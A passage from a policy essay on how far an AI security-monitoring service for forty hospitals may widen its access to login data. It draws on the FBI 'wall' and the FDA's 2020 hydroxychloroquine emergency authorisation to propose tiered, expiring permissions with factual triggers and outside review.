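Grewe concludes that no legal barrier kept the agent from the information. This makes the wall a weaker argument against written limits, but it is still an argument, because the agents' caution had a legal source. A court could refuse the next warrant or throw out evidence. Blame also worked in the opposite direction from the hospital operator's case, since agents risked their careers by sharing too much and risked nothing obvious by sharing too little. Under those conditions people restrict themselves more than a rule requires, and the extra restriction can do more harm than the rule itself.

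The same could happen at the hospitals. A night officer who has heard that login records are forbidden may also withhold an alert that merely mentions a user's name. A written duty to share would help somewhat, but the 1995 procedures contained one and people ignored it. The officer also needs someone who can tell her within minutes what the rule permits, and she must be able to act on the answer without fear.

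Changing the rules openly was also difficult. In October and December 2000 Reno turned down reforms because the offices concerned had not agreed unanimously. Even after Congress loosened the "primary purpose" test in October 2001, the special court rejected some of the department's main proposals, and that decision was overturned only on appeal, the first in the system's history. If nobody can revise a flawed limit in calm conditions, it is likely to stay in place until a disaster, and the change that follows may go too far.

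### When the work goes elsewhere

A firm limit can also fail without anybody breaking it. If the operator refuses to read login records, the hospitals may hire a competitor that reads everything. The effect of this substitution depends on whether a less limited service exists and what it costs to switch.

In the earlier calculation, widening the present service harms the people being monitored by $0.3m a month. Suppose a less restricted competitor would harm them by $0.8m. Refusing to widen causes none of this harm if the hospitals stay, but $0.8m a month if they leave, so it is better for the people being monitored only if the chance of the hospitals leaving is below 37.5%. If the hospitals would gain $3m from the wider service and switching costs them $4m, they will probably stay. If switching costs $1m, refusing may only change who does the monitoring, as it did when Anthropic refused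 and the Defense Department gave the work to competitors.

High switching costs keep hospitals with a restrained operator, but also with one that has dropped its restraint. The substitution argument is easy to misuse, because an operator that wants to widen its service can always claim that hospitals will otherwise move to a worse competitor. It should have to name the competitor and show that the hospitals could move. Staff can also turn to a substitute without any new contract, as when an impatient technician pastes a week of login records into a general chatbot.

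A limit that applies to every supplier largely avoids the problem. If all forty hospitals wrote the same ban on evaluating staff into their purchasing terms, a new supplier would be bound by it too, although the ban wouldn't stop the technician.

### A permission that lasted 79 days

People can agree in advance how a service may widen and how it will return to its original limits, as an alternative to a fixed limit or a hurried decision. American law on medicines has worked this way for years. In an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved use of a medicine, within conditions set by Congress. In 2020 it authorised the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for COVID-19 and withdrew the permission eleven weeks later.

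Before issuing an authorisation, the FDA must conclude that:

- the disease is serious or life-threatening;
- it is "reasonable to believe" that the product may be effective, given all the scientific evidence available;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Emergency authorisation has a much lower standard than ordinary approval, which requires solid evidence that a drug works. On 27 March 2020 the health secretary declared that circumstances justified emergency authorisations for drugs. The next day BARDA, the federal agency that develops medicines for emergencies, requested and received one for the two drugs. The FDA (2020) limited the permission to drugs from the national stockpile, for hospital patients weighing at least 50 kg who couldn't join a clinical trial.

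The evidence for the drugs was thin. They acted against the virus in laboratory tests, a brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement over an unspecified comparison group, and French researchers reported less virus in a study of 20 patients. President Trump had promoted the drugs at a briefing on 19 March, and critics accused the FDA of giving in to him, according to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*. The request is also little indication of how convinced the requesters were. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reported that Rick Bright, then head of BARDA, objected to imported doses from factories the FDA hadn't inspected. The FDA said it had tested the imported drugs. Bright was later transferred and sought his job back.

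Most of the evidence that ended the permission came from elsewhere. RECOVERY, a British trial, randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. Of 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 given usual care. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers said the result ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths. They stopped testing the drug on 5 June. On 15 June BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the authorisation, and the FDA did so the same day.

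In the memorandum explaining its decision, the FDA (2020) also reconsidered evidence it had relied on in March. Its reviewers now thought the recommended doses were too low to affect the virus, and that doses high enough to do so would be too toxic. The agency cited continuing reports of serious heart problems, though most of those patients had also taken another drug that can disturb heart rhythm.

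The FDA learned very little from the authorised use itself. Doctors were supposed to report how each patient fared. By late May the stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, and BARDA had reports on 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many courses had reached hospitals, so these figures don't give a reporting rate. The reports also had no comparison group, so even complete reporting couldn't have shown whether the drug worked.

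### Why the FDA could take it back

The FDA could revoke the authorisation without proving that the drug did harm, because the law let it act once the conditions for granting it no longer held. The FDA had neither requested the authorisation nor used it, but it was not fully independent of the agency that requested it, since both belonged to the same department under the same president.

The revocation also left nobody much worse off. Hydroxychloroquine was an old drug with 14 generic manufacturers (Congressional Research Service, 2020), so no single company had built a business on the authorisation. Patients already taking the stockpile's drugs could finish their treatment. The hospitals, however, come to depend on their service, so we can't safely assume that the same revocation rule would work as well there after two years.

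The revocation also had less effect because hydroxychloroquine was available elsewhere. CHEManager's *FDA Withdraws Hydroxychloroquine EUA* (2020) pointed out that doctors could still prescribe it from pharmacies, as they can any drug approved for another disease. The chloroquine in the authorisation was not approved for any disease, so the revocation closed the only legal route to that product. That mattered little, because the FDA (2020) understood that the stockpile had never distributed any.

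The authorisation had no fixed end date and was to last until the government ended the emergency declaration or the FDA revoked it. According to BioCentury, more than six weeks passed between the FDA's first safety concerns and the revocation. If RECOVERY had started three months later, the permission might well have lasted three months longer. A protective service could copy the test for revocation, the separate decision-maker and the provision for people already in treatment, but it should add an expiry date.

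The operator should also copy the British trial. It could give the wider permission to twenty hospitals chosen by lot and compare them with the other twenty. Real attacks would be too rare to show much about whether the permission helped. At the 5% monthly chance of attack assumed earlier, twenty unprotected hospitals would suffer an average of three attacks in three months. Halving the risk would reduce that to 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testers would therefore have to stage attacks at all forty hospitals. They could do that in calm conditions, so that no hospital goes without protection during a real emergency for the sake of an experiment.

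### Three tiers for the hospital service

Drexler thought people could adjust the mechanisms that control AI services as they gained experience and circumstances changed, and that a service could often ask for human advice easily. Under a tiered plan, people give most of that advice before the emergency, by approving a strategy while they have time to debate it. The service may then act quickly within that strategy.

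For the hospitals, the operator, the managers and the nurses' representatives might agree on this plan:

| | Normal | Heightened | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | A confirmed intrusion at one hospital that the service couldn't have detected | Confirmed intrusions at three hospitals within 72 hours |
| Task | One ransomware family | Also the methods used in that intrusion | The same as heightened |
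| Data | Network metadata | Also login records for accounts that can open patient files | Also login records for all accounts |
| Action rights | Alerts only | Alerts that name the machine | May disconnect up to 20 machines an hour |
| Ends after | 90 days | 14 days | 7 days, then back to heightened |

The plan also needs limits that no trigger can lift. The service never reads messages or patient files, never touches another company's systems and never helps to evaluate staff. Within a month of each widening, an outside reviewer compares what the service read with what it caught, and publishes the comparison for the hospitals and their staff.

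Access can return to normal automatically if each hospital signs expiring permissions for the higher tiers in advance. An outside body, such as the national cyber security agency, holds the permissions and releases them once it has confirmed that the trigger condition is met. Nobody has to find forty administrators during a night-time emergency, and the operator still can't grant itself access.

After the theft of the patient records, this plan would have given the operator most of what it wanted by Friday evening. For two weeks, the service would have watched the accounts that could open patient files at all forty hospitals. Reading even all the login records for two weeks would do about $0.14m of harm to other people, roughly a hundredth of the harm from a permission that lasts fifty months. The plan wouldn't have helped against a threat that nobody had foreseen when writing it. For that,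 the hospitals would need to make a new decision openly and accept that it might come late.

In 1997 Reno let FBI agents contact one designated New York prosecutor directly in certain intelligence cases, which was in effect an agreed exception to the wall. The exception lasted one year unless she renewed it, and her department renewed it every year. Grewe found no further complaints about the procedures from the New York prosecutors' office, which suggests that a small, explicit exception can relieve pressure that might otherwise build against the whole rule.

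### Pressure on the trigger

An agreed plan shifts much of the pressure to widen onto whoever decides that the trigger has occurred. The hydroxychloroquine case suggests that vague conditions are the most vulnerable to this pressure. The standard, that it be "reasonable to believe" the drug "may be effective", was loose enough to be met by a laboratory result and two small studies. If the hospitals' trigger were "a serious threat", an anxious official could decide almost any week that it had been met.

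A factual trigger is better because somebody has to sign a statement that others can check, such as that intruders have entered three named hospitals since Tuesday. An official's statement that the danger seems grave is hard to prove wrong. Factual triggers still produce errors. If each of forty hospitals wrongly confirmed an intrusion in 2% of months, there would be 0.8 false confirmations a month on average, and the heightened tier would be running about 31% of the time with no attacker present. Requiring a second opinion before a trigger counts would cut this sharply but add some hours' delay.

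An operator could also abuse the plan without making any false statements. Login records reveal many small irregularities that metadata doesn't, such as two nurses sharing a password or a former employee whose account still works. If the operator persuades the hospitals to count these as confirmed intrusions, each one found during the heightened tier restarts the 14 days. If three such findings a month arrive at random, the tier lasts about a month on average, and with ten a month it lasts more than ten months. The wider access produces the evidence used to extend it, and every extension follows the written rule.

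The hospitals could exclude anything the service finds with its wider access from counting as a trigger, and cap the heightened tier at 60 days a year unless they vote for more. But in a real campaign, the login records may be the only place where the next intrusion shows up. Such an intrusion would count if an outside investigator confirmed it from the hospital's own machines. The operator would have to wait perhaps a day or two for that confirmation, while the gang could continue its attack.
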